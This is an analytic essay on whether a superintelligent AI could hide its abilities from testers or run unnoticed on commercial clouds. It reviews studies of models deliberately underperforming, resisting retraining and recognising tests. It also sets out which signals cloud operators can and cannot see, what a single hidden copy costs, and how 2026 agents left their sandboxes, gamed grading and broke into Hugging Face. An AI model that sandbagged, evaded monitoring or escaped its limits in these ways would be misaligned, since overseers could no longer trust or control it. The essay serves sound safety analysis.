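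A score of 0.89 is well short of what reliable hiding requires. If the ratings for tests and real conversations follow bell curves of equal width, a model with that score could spot about 81 percent of tests while mistaking 19 percent of real conversations for tests. If it relied on this judgment to decide when to hide its ability, it would still show its full ability on roughly one test in five. It might do better on a famous benchmark that it recognized as a whole. Li and colleagues treat their figures as an upper bound, because a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to spot one unasked. Their reasoning assumes the models answered honestly, which the researchers did not check.

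A model can also register the difference without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) examined six openly available models and found in each a pattern of internal activity that separates test questions from ordinary chat, with a best score above 0.7 on the same scale. Yet at least 93.9 percent of each model's answers contained no sign that it had recognized a test, and the internal pattern barely predicted which answers contained such a sign. So the fact that a model doesn't mention being tested is weak evidence that it hasn't detected the test. The internal pattern is also weak evidence that the model uses the distinction, since a network can represent facts about a question that don't affect its answer.

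The best-known increase in evaluation awareness occurred during the training of o3, a model OpenAI released in 2025. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya, examines a part of that training that came before any safety training and aimed only to make the model more capable. The researchers gave successive versions of the model a set of alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The share of answers in which the model's written reasoning mentioned an alignment test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent, although this part of the training had included no such tests.

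On capability tests, the same measure stayed at zero throughout. A model hiding its intelligence has to recognize these tests, so the zero is somewhat reassuring. But broader reasoning about graders and oversight did increase on both kinds of test, and a model may recognize more than it writes down.

Researchers still disagree about whether models behave differently when they recognize a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarizes work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say someone is testing them. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognizing a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. But *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic experiment in which suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's tendency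 to mention tests made it misbehave more often in some cases. This suggests that some models do act on what they recognize, although the experiment concerned good behavior rather than ability.

### Holding back on purpose

The first studies of strategic underperformance mostly gave the model a reason to fail. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critical review, describes two of them. In one, the researchers instructed the model to answer wrongly when a right answer might reveal dangerous information. In the other, they gave it the goal of advancing mathematics and told it that it would not be deployed if it got more than half the answers right. The model scored lower than it did without that warning, and it explained why in its written reasoning. These experiments show that models can underperform when given a reason to, but not that they do so for purposes of their own.

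OpenAI's work on o3 comes closer, because one of its tests gave the model no goal. The model learned from a document that a high score would have an unwelcome consequence, such as the loss of the ability being tested. It deliberately underperformed in 1.7 percent of samples late in its capability training and in 10.8 percent by the time of release, after safety training. Its test-related reasoning also increased during capability training. That increase disappeared when the researchers reversed the rule so that a low score would block deployment, which means the stated incentive made a difference.

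Researchers disagree about the motive. *Model Incrimination* makes the general point that worrying behavior can come from confusion, and a model that reads a document about score limits may conclude that its user wants a low score. Critics of the o3 finding eliminated the behavior by making the instructions less confusing. Its defenders reply that o3 held back under many different wordings when the consequence concerned deployment or its own abilities, but not when the consequence was something else. They claim only that avoiding such consequences explains part of the behavior. Even if they are right, o3 answered as usual in about nine out of ten samples, in a scenario designed to encourage it to hold back.

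A model hiding superintelligence would have to hold back far more consistently. If it succeeded 99 percent of the time, and each occasion was independent, its chance of getting through 1,000 occasions without a slip would be 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. To have an even chance of getting through a million, it could slip only about seven times in ten million. These figures somewhat understate its chance of staying hidden, because someone also has to notice the slip, and a single brilliant answer might pass for luck. But a leading model's users include specialists in every field, who share surprising answers.

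Small models hide their ability much more crudely than this. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) found that an older small model told to underperform on multiple-choice questions gave an obviously lopsided spread of answers.

### What testers can draw out

*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applies to AI a method psychologists have long used to catch people who fake memory loss. Someone who doesn't know the answers to 100 questions with four options each should get about 25 right by guessing. Someone who gets only 10 right almost certainly knows many of the answers and is avoiding them, because guessing produces a score that low less than once in a thousand tries. The test catches only clumsy fakers, though, and the small models in the study did not show this pattern.

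The most realistic trial of detection so far came from the UK's AI Security Institute and its partners. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) split into two teams. One team prepared five models, two of which it had trained to underperform on certain tests. Each of those two had to score at least 10 percentage points below its actual ability on at least one test. The other team had to identify the underperforming models without knowing how any of the five had been trained.

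After 160 hours of work without permission to train the models, the testers judged one of the five correctly. They suspected all three honest models and were confident that one of the two underperformers was the only model fit for release. After a further 80 hours with permission to train, they got two of the five right, about as many as they would have by flipping coins. These results are good evidence for the fourth premise as long as testers can only ask questions and read answers.

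The same study contains the best evidence against the premise. When the researchers briefly trained the models on a single correct answer to a question from the test, both underperformers showed their full ability on that test. The testers had run out of time to try this on every model and test. The method was better at removing underperformance than at proving it, since honest models sometimes improved too. Training on other kinds of task didn't work. The researchers also warn that a model trained to underperform on cue may reveal its ability more easily than one that holds back for reasons of its own.

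Researchers can also look inside a model. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports that holding back changes how a model's components work together. The researchers switched off the components whose connections had changed most and recovered much of the suppressed ability, with little damage to the model's honest performance. Taylor and colleagues had more mixed results with internal measurements, which correctly flagged one underperforming model but also wrongly flagged honest models with odd habits of speech.

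Developers have also run simpler checks. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic had an AI model look for deliberate underperformance in 1,000 transcripts of dangerous-capability tests, including some from partly trained versions. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi objects that it would take a miracle for a model to hide its abilities and also write in its visible reasoning that it was doing so. By his account, Anthropic's reply is that a model would be unlikely to hide its abilities without ever mentioning it. That is reasonable for a model that underperforms occasionally, but the check gives little protection against one that has learned not to mention it.

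### The argument from training scores

A more basic objection is that training tends to remove any habit of holding back. In the first and largest stage of training, the model predicts the next word of a text, and the training procedure corrects the weights after each error. In later stages, the model attempts tasks such as programming problems, and the procedure strengthens whatever led to success. Holding back lowers the score in both cases, so an ability that grew out of training should have raised the training scores, which the developer watches throughout.

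Suppose a model can solve a problem but deliberately fails in 90 of 100 attempts. The ten successes earn more reward, so training makes attempts like them more common. The next hundred attempts might contain fifteen successes, and the hundred after that thirty. Partial hiding is therefore unstable under training. The evidence also suggests that capability training makes models pursue high scores more strongly. In *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a model in capability training increasingly followed hints about what would earn reward over direct instructions.

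One reply is that the model might hold back during training as well. Reward can strengthen only what the model tries, so training can't improve a skill that the model never uses successfully. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this is possible by training a mid-sized model to do badly at programming whenever a task appeared to belong to a safety test. The model's code normally passed about 65 percent of checks, but only about 20 percent when it held back. Reward-based training did not raise the lower figure. Versions with a weaker habit of underperforming did recover, as did models that had only been instructed to fail.

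So a model can resist reward-based training, but in this experiment the researchers had created the resistance themselves. When they trained the model directly on correct solutions, its full programming ability came back after about 100 training steps. On a set of biology questions, 10 steps were enough. The first stage of ordinary training also compares the model's output with a correct answer and doesn't depend on the model succeeding by itself, so it is hard to see how a model could hide a growing ability there.

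Jang and colleagues also looked for the behavior in leading models that nobody had trained to resist. Models that knew only that they were in training mostly answered honestly or withheld dangerous information for safety reasons. But when models came across facts about their training in files, an AI judge classified 17.9 percent of trials as attempts to avoid retraining even when the files said little, and 23.3 percent when they explained the whole situation. There were only 240 trials at each level of detail, and the classifications rest on what the models wrote. The researchers concluded that many models reason about such a strategy but don't carry it out, and that sustained resistance would take much more than sporadic attempts.

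Another weakness of this reply is that holding back can only protect an ability the model already has. If a model never shows superhuman skill in training, training never rewards it, so the skill has to come from somewhere else.

The other reply is that models gain abilities nobody trained or scored. This does happen. For example, o3 got better at recognizing alignment tests without being trained to. Heidari and colleagues found the internal difference between tests and chat in two models that had been through only the first stage of training. A model could likewise pick up a chemistry skill that no developer thought to measure, and no training score would directly reveal it.

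Generalization can't hide a superintelligence nearly as well, because its abilities would include mathematics and programming, where developers score models most heavily. Unless it failed on purpose at the tasks where training pushes hardest toward success, its scores would reveal it. General intelligence should also help with predicting text, so it would be visible in the first stage of training too.

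### A hidden margin and a hidden superintelligence

Suppose two models take the same 400-question test. Model A answers 240 correctly (60 percent) but could answer 300 (75 percent). Model B also answers 240 correctly but could answer all 400 and outdo every human expert in practically every field. Testers would learn different things about the two models from the same checks.

Further training is the best check on Model A. If its score jumps to 75 percent after a few correct examples, it probably had the ability already, because a few examples can't teach a model much. Testers still couldn't be sure that it had been hiding anything, since an honest model might also have misunderstood the format. That uncertainty may not matter much for safety, because they would now know what the model can do.

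With Model B, the same training should push the score well past 75 percent, which would itself be alarming. The score might not rise further, because people can't write correct example answers to problems that no person can solve. The examples may not need to be that good, though. In the programming experiment by Jang and colleagues, correct solutions from a smaller model were enough to restore the larger model to its own level. Testers could also set unsolved problems whose answers a machine can check, such as mathematical proofs. Model B could still start answering the 400 questions correctly while hiding its other abilities, which would fit the finding that training on one kind of task doesn't expose underperformance on another.

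Comparing a model with its siblings, meaning earlier, smaller or partly trained models from the same developer, can fail to reveal hidden capability. Suppose the siblings' results suggest that a model of this size should score about 68 percent, give or take 8 points. Scores of 60 and 75 percent would then both be unremarkable, so the comparison would not reveal Model A's hidden margin. Such comparisons can also mislead. Taylor and colleagues found that the small model they used for reference scored a surprising 97 percent at tic-tac-toe, ahead of some much larger models.

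Model B's hidden ability is much too large to be explained by that kind of uncertainty. Model B would have been built with data, chips and methods similar to those used for its siblings, so either it alone made an enormous leap or its siblings are hiding superintelligence too. The story is even harder to believe when competitors are considered, because the two leading models were level on the Epoch index in November 2026. If one of them were secretly a superintelligence, it would have had to match its rival's genuine score by luck or imitation.

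Researchers can detect that a model is suppressing something by inspecting its internal representations, and they may recover a margin like Model A's by switching off the components responsible. In experiments, they can confirm the result because they know how well the model did before they taught it to hold back. Nobody has a known superintelligence to calibrate the method on, so researchers might learn that Model B was holding back but not by how much. But Model B would have to suppress its ability on almost every task, which would give inspectors far more chances to find the signs. Most of this work has used small or mid-sized open models, and the results may not carry over to the largest ones.

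A model that isn't superintelligent will almost certainly score below superintelligent level. A superintelligence will do so only if it hides its ability successfully, which has some probability h. Low scores therefore multiply the odds that the model is a superintelligence by about h. Someone who starts at odds of 1 to 99 and sets h at one in ten should end up at 1 to 990. The studies of evaluation awareness and underperformance are a reason to choose a higher h than one might have in 2023. Even if a superintelligence were certain to hide successfully, low scores would leave the odds unchanged.

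The starting odds have to come from elsewhere, and the argument from training keeps them low. Some leading models could quite plausibly score 10 or 15 points higher on certain tests than their developers have seen, sometimes because the models underperform deliberately and probably more often because nobody prompted them in the right way. Yampolskiy's "We would not know" fairly describes a gap of that size, at least when testers can't train the model. It is much less convincing for a superintelligence, which would have had to hide its abilities from the training that produced it.

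## Could it run on a commercial cloud without the operator noticing?

An escaped copy has to find its own machines, unlike a model that hides its ability from its developer. It could rent them, take over machines a customer rents, or use capacity the cloud company thinks is idle. The chance that somebody notices depends on which it does, but more on how many machines it needs.

### How a cloud keeps track of its machines

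A customer opens an account with a name, contact details and a way to pay. The operator sets a quota that limits how many machines of each kind the account can run at once. A new account usually gets few or no AI chips until the customer asks for more. The customer can then order a virtual machine, which is a share of a physical server that behaves like a separate computer. Scheduling software finds a server with enough free processors and memory, reserves the share and starts the machine. A large AI model usually takes a whole server because it needs all of the server's chips.

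The operator measures what a rented machine uses until the customer shuts it down, and bills the customer's account. NIST's official definition of a cloud includes *measured service*, which means that the system meters resources such as storage, processing and bandwidth so that both the provider and the customer can monitor and report their use.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists the data that cloud providers already collect for commercial purposes: how many chip-hours each customer has used (one chip-hour is one chip running for one hour), which types of chip, how those chips connect to each other, power draw, and network traffic.

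An intruder would attract less attention by renting a server openly than by using one without an account. Without an account, it would have to get past the operator's own inventory, because the scheduling records would show a busy server that nobody was being billed for. Cloud companies run a lot of their own software on similar machines, so staff might assume for a while that the mismatch came from an internal project. But AI chips are scarce and expensive, so the people who plan capacity have a strong reason to find out who is using each one.

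### What the operator can't see

Most of these records describe a machine from the outside. Operators generally promise not to read their customers' data, and some offer hardware that encrypts a machine's memory so that even their own staff can't read it. Operators also leave part of the security work to customers. Amazon's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign on Amazon EC2* places the misuse of a customer's stolen login details on the customer's side of a "shared responsibility model". An operator may therefore know that an account ran eight AI chips all month without knowing which model they ran or how intelligent it was.

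Operators can still make informed guesses. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) points out that a customer who rents many chips joined by a very fast network is much more likely than others to be planning a large training run, and that billing data is enough to show this. It also cites a study by Weiss and colleagues in which software distinguished AI workloads across ten model designs with 95 percent accuracy.

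That accuracy would not be enough to find one escaped copy. If an operator ran a test that was right 95 percent of the time on 100,000 workloads, one of which was the copy, it would wrongly flag about 5,000 of the others. Even a perfect test of this kind could show only that the chips were running an AI model, which is what most customers rent them for.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists reliably classifying customers' work as an unsolved problem, especially when they try to disguise it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) is stricter because it asks how countries could check each other's compliance with a treaty. It assumes many customers of one cloud might secretly be a single actor. One method it considers is checking whether the values in a machine's memory keep changing, since only training changes the weights. It estimates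 that this could be feasible within three years, but an operator would need some access to memory that privacy protections now block.

All four works are mainly about detecting large training runs. None offers a way to pick out one unusual model among thousands of ordinary ones that are only running inference.

### The footprint of one copy

A model with one trillion weights, each stored in one byte, takes up one terabyte. To run at a useful speed, it has to fit entirely in the memory of AI chips. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight of them has 1,128 gigabytes, enough to hold the model and leave 128 gigabytes for the text it is working on. Such a server draws roughly 10 kilowatts. At the $2 per chip-hour used earlier for training, it costs $16 an hour, or about $140,000 a year.

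Epoch AI put xAI's Colossus 2, the largest AI data center in operation in September 2026, at about 946 megawatts. That is enough for about 95,000 of these servers, so one copy would use about 0.001 percent of the power. A 1 percent change in the site's consumption would equal the load of nearly 950 copies. Nobody could find a single copy from the electricity meter, and the billing records would list it as a small customer with no overdue payments.

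One copy could also get a lot done. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a simple model has to read all of its weights from memory to produce each one. Eight H200 chips can read about 38 terabytes per second, so a simple model with about one terabyte of weights could write at most 38 tokens per second, or about ten times the speed of human speech. Each read of the weights can also produce a token for each of dozens of separate texts. A hidden AI could therefore work on many problems from one server and might have little use for thousands of copies.

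A superintelligence might be much larger than this example. silverjaanus puts a leading model at several terabytes, which would take several servers. A model of ten trillion weights would need about ten servers, which together would cost $1.4 million a year, and hyperscalers have many customers who spend more than that. If a single copy had a valid account and its bill was paid, the chance that the operator wouldn't notice it could reasonably be put close to 1.

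### Thousands of copies, or more training

The same arithmetic looks very different at a larger scale. The table assumes 10 kilowatts per server and $2 per chip-hour throughout.

| Use | Eight-chip servers | Power | Share of a 946-megawatt site | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | 1 | 10 kilowatts | 0.001% | $140,000 a year |
| Smallest setup for retraining all the weights | 15 | 150 kilowatts | 0.02% | $2.1 million a year |
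| 1,000 copies | 1,000 | 10 megawatts | 1% | $140 million a year |
| 10,000 copies | 10,000 | 100 megawatts | 11% | $1.4 billion a year |
| Training run on 100,000 chips | 12,500 | 125 megawatts | 13% | $694 million for 145 days |

A customer running a hundred copies might pass for a medium-sized software company. A customer who wants a thousand servers of this kind usually can't order them on a website. The operator has to set the chips aside, often months ahead and in competition with other buyers, and its staff will want a contract and evidence that the customer can pay. At ten thousand copies, the customer would be renting more than a tenth of the largest AI site in the world, and people across the industry would ask who it was.

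The operator would notice a very large customer but might not learn that an AI was behind it. To get through the sales process, the AI would need a company with a plausible business, and probably people to sign for it. Dividing the work among several operators would make each share smaller, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* names this as a limit on checks by individual providers. But dividing the work wouldn't reduce the total cost or the number of chips, and each additional operator could ask questions.

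Common training methods need about 16 bytes of memory per weight, because the machine has to store corrections and running averages alongside the weights. Further training of a model with a trillion weights would therefore take at least 16 terabytes of memory, or 15 servers. An escaped copy with $5,760 a day could start retraining itself without drawing much attention.

The copy would get very little training for the money. At 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second each, the 120 chips in those servers could do 4.8 × 10^16 FLOP per second. They would take about 330 years to complete a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the earlier example for a leading model. Small amounts of training can change a habit or bring out a skill that a model already has, but they are very unlikely to turn an ordinary escaped model into a superintelligence. To finish in months, the copy would have to rent on the scale of the last row. *Hardware-Level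 Governance of AI Compute* notes that large training runs have a distinctive, sustained power draw, although climate simulations and financial models can look similar on a power meter. So a copy that stayed small enough to escape notice would almost certainly have had to be superintelligent when it escaped, unless it found a vastly more efficient way to train.

### Why the machines have to be close together

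Spreading one mind across a huge number of machines would avoid the need for a conspicuous customer, but the mind would be very slow, as silverjaanus acknowledges. A model works through its layers one after another. Inside a server, chips pass the results along in millionths of a second, but a signal in optical fiber covers about 200,000 kilometers per second, so it needs about 0.05 seconds to travel 10,000 kilometers.

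Suppose a model has 100 layers, and each sits on a machine 10,000 kilometers from the next:

- One token: 100 × 0.05 = 5 seconds
- An answer of 1,000 tokens: 5,000 seconds, or about 83 minutes
- The same answer on one eight-chip server: 1,000 ÷ 38 = about 26 seconds

Phones and home computers would do worse, because a whole layer of a very large model may not fit on one of them. Several devices would then have to exchange partial results within each layer. With two exchanges per layer and 0.1 seconds for each round trip, one token would take 20 seconds and the answer would take five and a half hours. Faster chips would barely help, because nearly all of that time is spent sending signals. The estimate leaves out slow home connections and devices that people switch off.

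Fewer, larger pieces would reduce the delay. Ten distant machines with ten layers each would take half a second per token, or about eight minutes for the answer, but each would have to hold 100 gigabytes of weights. A chain of machines can also work on many texts at once, so its total output could be large even if each text took a long time. If the machines were in neighboring data centers, a thousandth of a second apart, the delay would hardly matter. These figures are strong evidence against a mind split into thousands of fragments around the world, such as the one silverjaanus imagines, but not against one split between two buildings in the same city.

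### How long people have gone unnoticed

People have hidden on other people's computers for decades, and their record gives a rough idea of how long a copy on stolen machines might last. The usual measure is dwell time, the number of days between a break-in and its discovery. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports a median dwell time of 14 days in the cases that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for both espionage cases and cases of North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs under false identities. BRICKSTORM, a family of malicious software, stayed in place for nearly 400 days in some cases. Mandiant (2026) attributes the rise in the overall median largely to a subset of intruders who remain hidden for a long time.

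If an intruder ran the same risk of discovery every day, a median of 122 days to discovery would give it about one chance in eight of lasting a year. An AI that depended on ten separate break-ins, each with the same risk, would have about one chance in a billion of getting through the year with none of them discovered. The AI might lose one machine without losing the rest, but investigators who find a strange program on one machine usually look for it elsewhere.

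The long stays are weaker evidence that an escaped copy could hide than they seem. Kutscher explains that these intruders favor routers and similar network devices, which ordinary security software doesn't cover. Such devices have too little storage to hold a terabyte of weights, and they can't run a large model. Spies can use them because copying documents takes little computing power. But Mandiant can measure only the intrusions that somebody discovered, so the true typical stay is longer if some are never found. Kutscher also notes that many organizations delete their logs after 90 days, so they can't reconstruct how a year-old break-in began.

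Illicit cryptocurrency mining is a closer comparison, because miners, like a running AI model, keep processors busy around the clock. AWS reported a campaign that began on November 2, 2025, in which intruders with stolen login details had mining software running within ten minutes of getting in and tried to use up each account's whole quota. Amazon's engineers discovered the campaign when they saw similar techniques in several customers' accounts. AWS doesn't say how long the mining lasted in any of them, and its report also promotes the security product that raised the alerts.

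Cryptocurrency miners have a reason to take as many machines as they can, since twice as many machines earn twice as much. A patient AI could take less, and small thefts last longer. TrendAI ran decoy servers from May 2025 to July 2026, recorded 1,180 attempted break-ins through one known weakness, and identified mining software that nobody had documented before. So a program can circulate before security researchers have documented it. TrendAI found this one through its decoys rather than through a victim's complaint.

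Some machines go unnoticed because their owners forget them. In 2015, the researchers Jonathan Koomey and Jon Taylor found that about 30 percent of the roughly 4,000 company servers they studied had done no useful work for at least six months. These servers are only partly comparable to a hidden AI. An idle server draws little attention because it does almost nothing, whereas one that runs a large model uses a lot of power and, on a cloud, also appears on somebody's bill every month.

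### Living on other people's models

Since 2024, criminals have also been stealing access to AI models, which security companies call LLMjacking (LLM stands for large language model, the type behind chatbots). The thief uses an access key stolen from a company or finds a model left open to the internet, and the owner pays. Sysdig (2026), a cloud security company, cites a count of roughly 175,000 exposed installations of Ollama, a program people use to run models on their own machines, in more than 130 countries.

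Whether anyone notices depends on the volume of use. In IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?*, Sysdig's Crystal Morin says that a thief with modest use "might fly under the radar", while one who uses 2 billion tokens a day may cause a visible spike. At 38 tokens per second, a single stream of text comes to about 3.3 million tokens a day, so reaching 2 billion would take about 600 streams. Many thieves use far more than one stream. Shivam (2026) reports a case from the security company CrowdStrike in which an intruder made nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes.

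The most elaborate example so far is an agent that researchers at the security company Symantec described on October 21, 2026. That summer they had set up a honeypot, a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) explains that the agent's operators mistook the decoy for a real model and sent it their complete instructions, which told the model to look for vulnerable computers, break into them, steal data and install mining software. The agent could take up to 100,000 steps without asking a person for approval. Its operators gave it about 74 software tools and named one of its modes "Skynet", after the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films.

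A day later, a second request to the decoy contained a script for installing mining software, this time apparently meant for servers that handle camera feeds. The decoy recorded more than 127,000 outside requests in all, though most were only attempts to find open models or try stolen keys.

*Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that Symantec describes the agent's design as self-sustaining, but gives no figure for the number of victims. The decoy did not run the attackers' tools (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026), so Symantec has direct evidence of what the operators wanted but did not see the plan succeed. The reports also do not establish how long the agent had been in use before it reached the decoy.

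People wrote this agent, chose its goals and stood to collect the money. It also has no model of its own to hide. A hijacked model does the planning, so the agent is only as capable as the model it finds. A superintelligence could use hijacked models as assistants, but it would still need somewhere to run its own weights, and an ordinary office computer with an open Ollama installation can't hold a model of that size.

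### Paying its own way

An escaped copy would last longest if it paid for its own machines, because stolen ones tend to be discovered. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines whether an AI could do this, and defines such a system as one that can keep itself running without continuing human involvement. ITWeb sums up the requirements as earning money, holding it, buying computing and copying itself. The paper's somewhat broader definition requires the agent to work without supervision, obtain and spend its own resources, survive the loss of any one machine, and adapt when conditions change.

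To support itself, the agent's expected income has to cover its costs:

E[R] ≥ C(inference) + C(tools) + C(cloud) + C(transactions) + C(retries)

R is the revenue over some period, and the costs cover running the model, paid software tools, rented machines, payment fees and failed attempts. Earning some money this way is already possible. Qu and colleagues cite a builder's report of an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week. They also cite a system whose developer puts its running cost at about a dollar an hour, or $168 a week. The blog's income would have just covered that cost. The trillion-weight copy in the earlier example costs $2,688 a week, so $200 would run it for about half a day.

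The agents in the paper did badly at more demanding work. On a 2025 test based on real freelance projects, a leading agent completed 2.5 percent of the projects to a professional standard. Agents have improved since then, and a superintelligence would hardly share their limitations anyway. Its rent would be $384 a day, which a good freelance programmer can earn. Getting hired would be a risk, because clients and payment companies often want to know who they are dealing with. The North Korean IT workers in Mandiant's cases also had to hide who they were, but they were people and could appear on a video call.

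Holding money is the most clearly demonstrated condition. Whoever has the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet controls the funds, and no bank has to approve the owner. Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a social media account, has managed such a wallet. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes special hardware in which an agent can generate a key that not even the person who launched the agent can extract. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) objects that a wallet does not make an agent independent, because whoever runs the servers can still shut them down. The objection is sound, which is why the last condition matters so much. A public blockchain also keeps a practically permanent record of every payment, which investigators can study even when no names are attached.

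There are also ways for an AI to pay for computing. Some AI services and smaller cloud providers accept cryptocurrency, and Google and others have published methods for software to make payments by itself. Qu and colleagues cite these as components that already work, but they don't report an agent that earned enough to rent a large server and then kept it running for months.

The best example of copying is Spore.fun, an experiment that began in 2024. Its agents have their own wallets, raise money by issuing cryptocurrency tokens, and launch successors. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* cites observations that some lines survived and others died out when money ran short. People built the platform for this purpose, and Qu and colleagues point out that most such projects depend on one fragile source of income, usually novelty coins. The agents pass on mainly code and settings, which are far smaller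 than a leading model's weights. A superintelligence would have to move its own terabyte of weights, which would take about 13 minutes over a link of 10 gigabits per second and appear in the network records at both ends.

Each of the four conditions has been at least partly demonstrated, but no known agent has met all of them for long. According to ITWeb, the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 met none. ITWeb nevertheless calls the remaining gap "four procurement decisions" rather than a research problem. That understates the difficulty for present-day agents. Qu and colleagues name two unsolved technical problems: small errors build up over long tasks, and agents damage their own abilities when they try to improve themselves. A superintelligence would presumably have overcome both, so ITWeb's description fits it better than it fits any known agent.

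Even a superintelligence would have trouble surviving while staying small. Qu and colleagues describe survival as a race in which the agent has to start new copies faster than operators shut old ones down. Suppose operators remove a tenth of the copies every month. If the AI starts new ones at the same rate, it stays the same size, but with only a handful of copies it could lose them all by chance. If it starts them at twice that rate, it grows by 10 percent a month, and ten copies become a thousand in about four years, which would cost $140 million a year to run. Each copy removed also gives the operator's engineers something to compare with other accounts, which is how Amazon's engineers found the miners.

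## What the rogue-agent incidents of 2026 show

Several times in 2026, AI agents got into other people's computers, and in some cases the agents' developers learned of it only weeks or months later. These are the closest recorded events to an AI running unseen on commercial machines. All of the agents ran on models with known developers, so none of them was the hidden system that the claim describes. But the cases show how long unsanctioned activity can go on before anyone understands it.

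News accounts differ on the dates of the largest case, the attack on Hugging Face in July. The best sources for it are OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), done with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The other cases are less well documented. The security company Sophos describes three break-ins by Anthropic's models, and Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* lists the Google and Medicare cases. Simonnet's *The Rise of Rogue AI Agents* covers Meta's, and PJ Media's *Cases of AI Agents 'Freeing Themselves' and Going Rogue* (2026) covers ROME, an agent that a team affiliated with Alibaba was training.

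| What the agents did | When it began | Who noticed, and when | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME mined cryptocurrency on its developers' own servers | Unclear | Its developers, from security alerts | By early March |
| Anthropic's Claude models broke into three organizations | April | Anthropic, in late July, by reviewing old test runs | July 30 |
| Google's Gemini broke into three companies | May | Unclear | Unclear |
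| An OpenAI agent accessed Australia's Medicare statistics portal | June 18 | OpenAI, in August | September |
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | July 11, after reaching the internet on July 8 | Hugging Face, by July 13; OpenAI, on July 20 | July 16 (Hugging Face); July 21 (OpenAI) |
| Agents under test at the UK's AI Security Institute tried to trick real people | Unclear | The Institute | Early August |
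| A Meta agent compromised an outside system | Unclear | A testing partner, not Meta | Unclear |

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. In the test, an agent has to exploit a known weakness in a program and bring back a hidden piece of data, the "flag", as proof. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated environments with no direct internet access. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, to see their full ability. The test involved GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent. The research model played the larger role.

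On July 8, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on these tests. Some had tasks that no agent could complete, because the weakness they involved could not be exploited. That evening, an agent stuck on an impossible task posted a request for help in a service the agents shared for downloading software. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using the service as a message board. By the end of July 13, roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files there, according to METR. OpenAI later counted 198 tasks out of 898 that no model had ever solved, and found that 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198.

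The agents were trying to get a passing grade. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the flag for any task, but in their written reasoning they assumed that the grading program would also check the record of their work and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They divided up the work of getting around this check, and one agent handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. The break-in at Hugging Face grew out of that effort. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never built the check, so the agents could have simply submitted their flags.

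OpenAI reports that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online, while METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the grading worked, and less to steal answers. In both accounts, the goal was narrow and came from the test.

About 700 of the 1,200 agents joined the attack. Between July 11 and July 13, agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, they went from a single server to administrator-level access across several clusters of linked machines. According to the blogger Dubach, Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack lists 17,613 actions.

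METR's figures are approximate. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript was so long that they relied on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read most of the material. OpenAI chose the period they examined and could remove confidential details, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing else that mattered to the conclusions.

### How OpenAI found out

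Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack. On July 16, it announced that it had caught an attack by an autonomous AI agent and had reported it to law enforcement. Hugging Face didn't know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

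On July 19, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems. The next day, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in to its systems, and that OpenAI's name had come up in its own investigation. OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident on July 21.

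OpenAI had received warnings long before that. On May 12, agents in training runs began leaving each other notes. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and accessing the internet against the rules. On June 27, a security alert led responders to a test whose agents were using the download service in the same way, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. On July 4, the agents' traffic took the service down completely, and the next day responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They fixed the weaknesses they knew about, and the tests resumed on July 7. The incident-response leaders still didn't know about the message board or what it meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some of these signs and failed to act on others.

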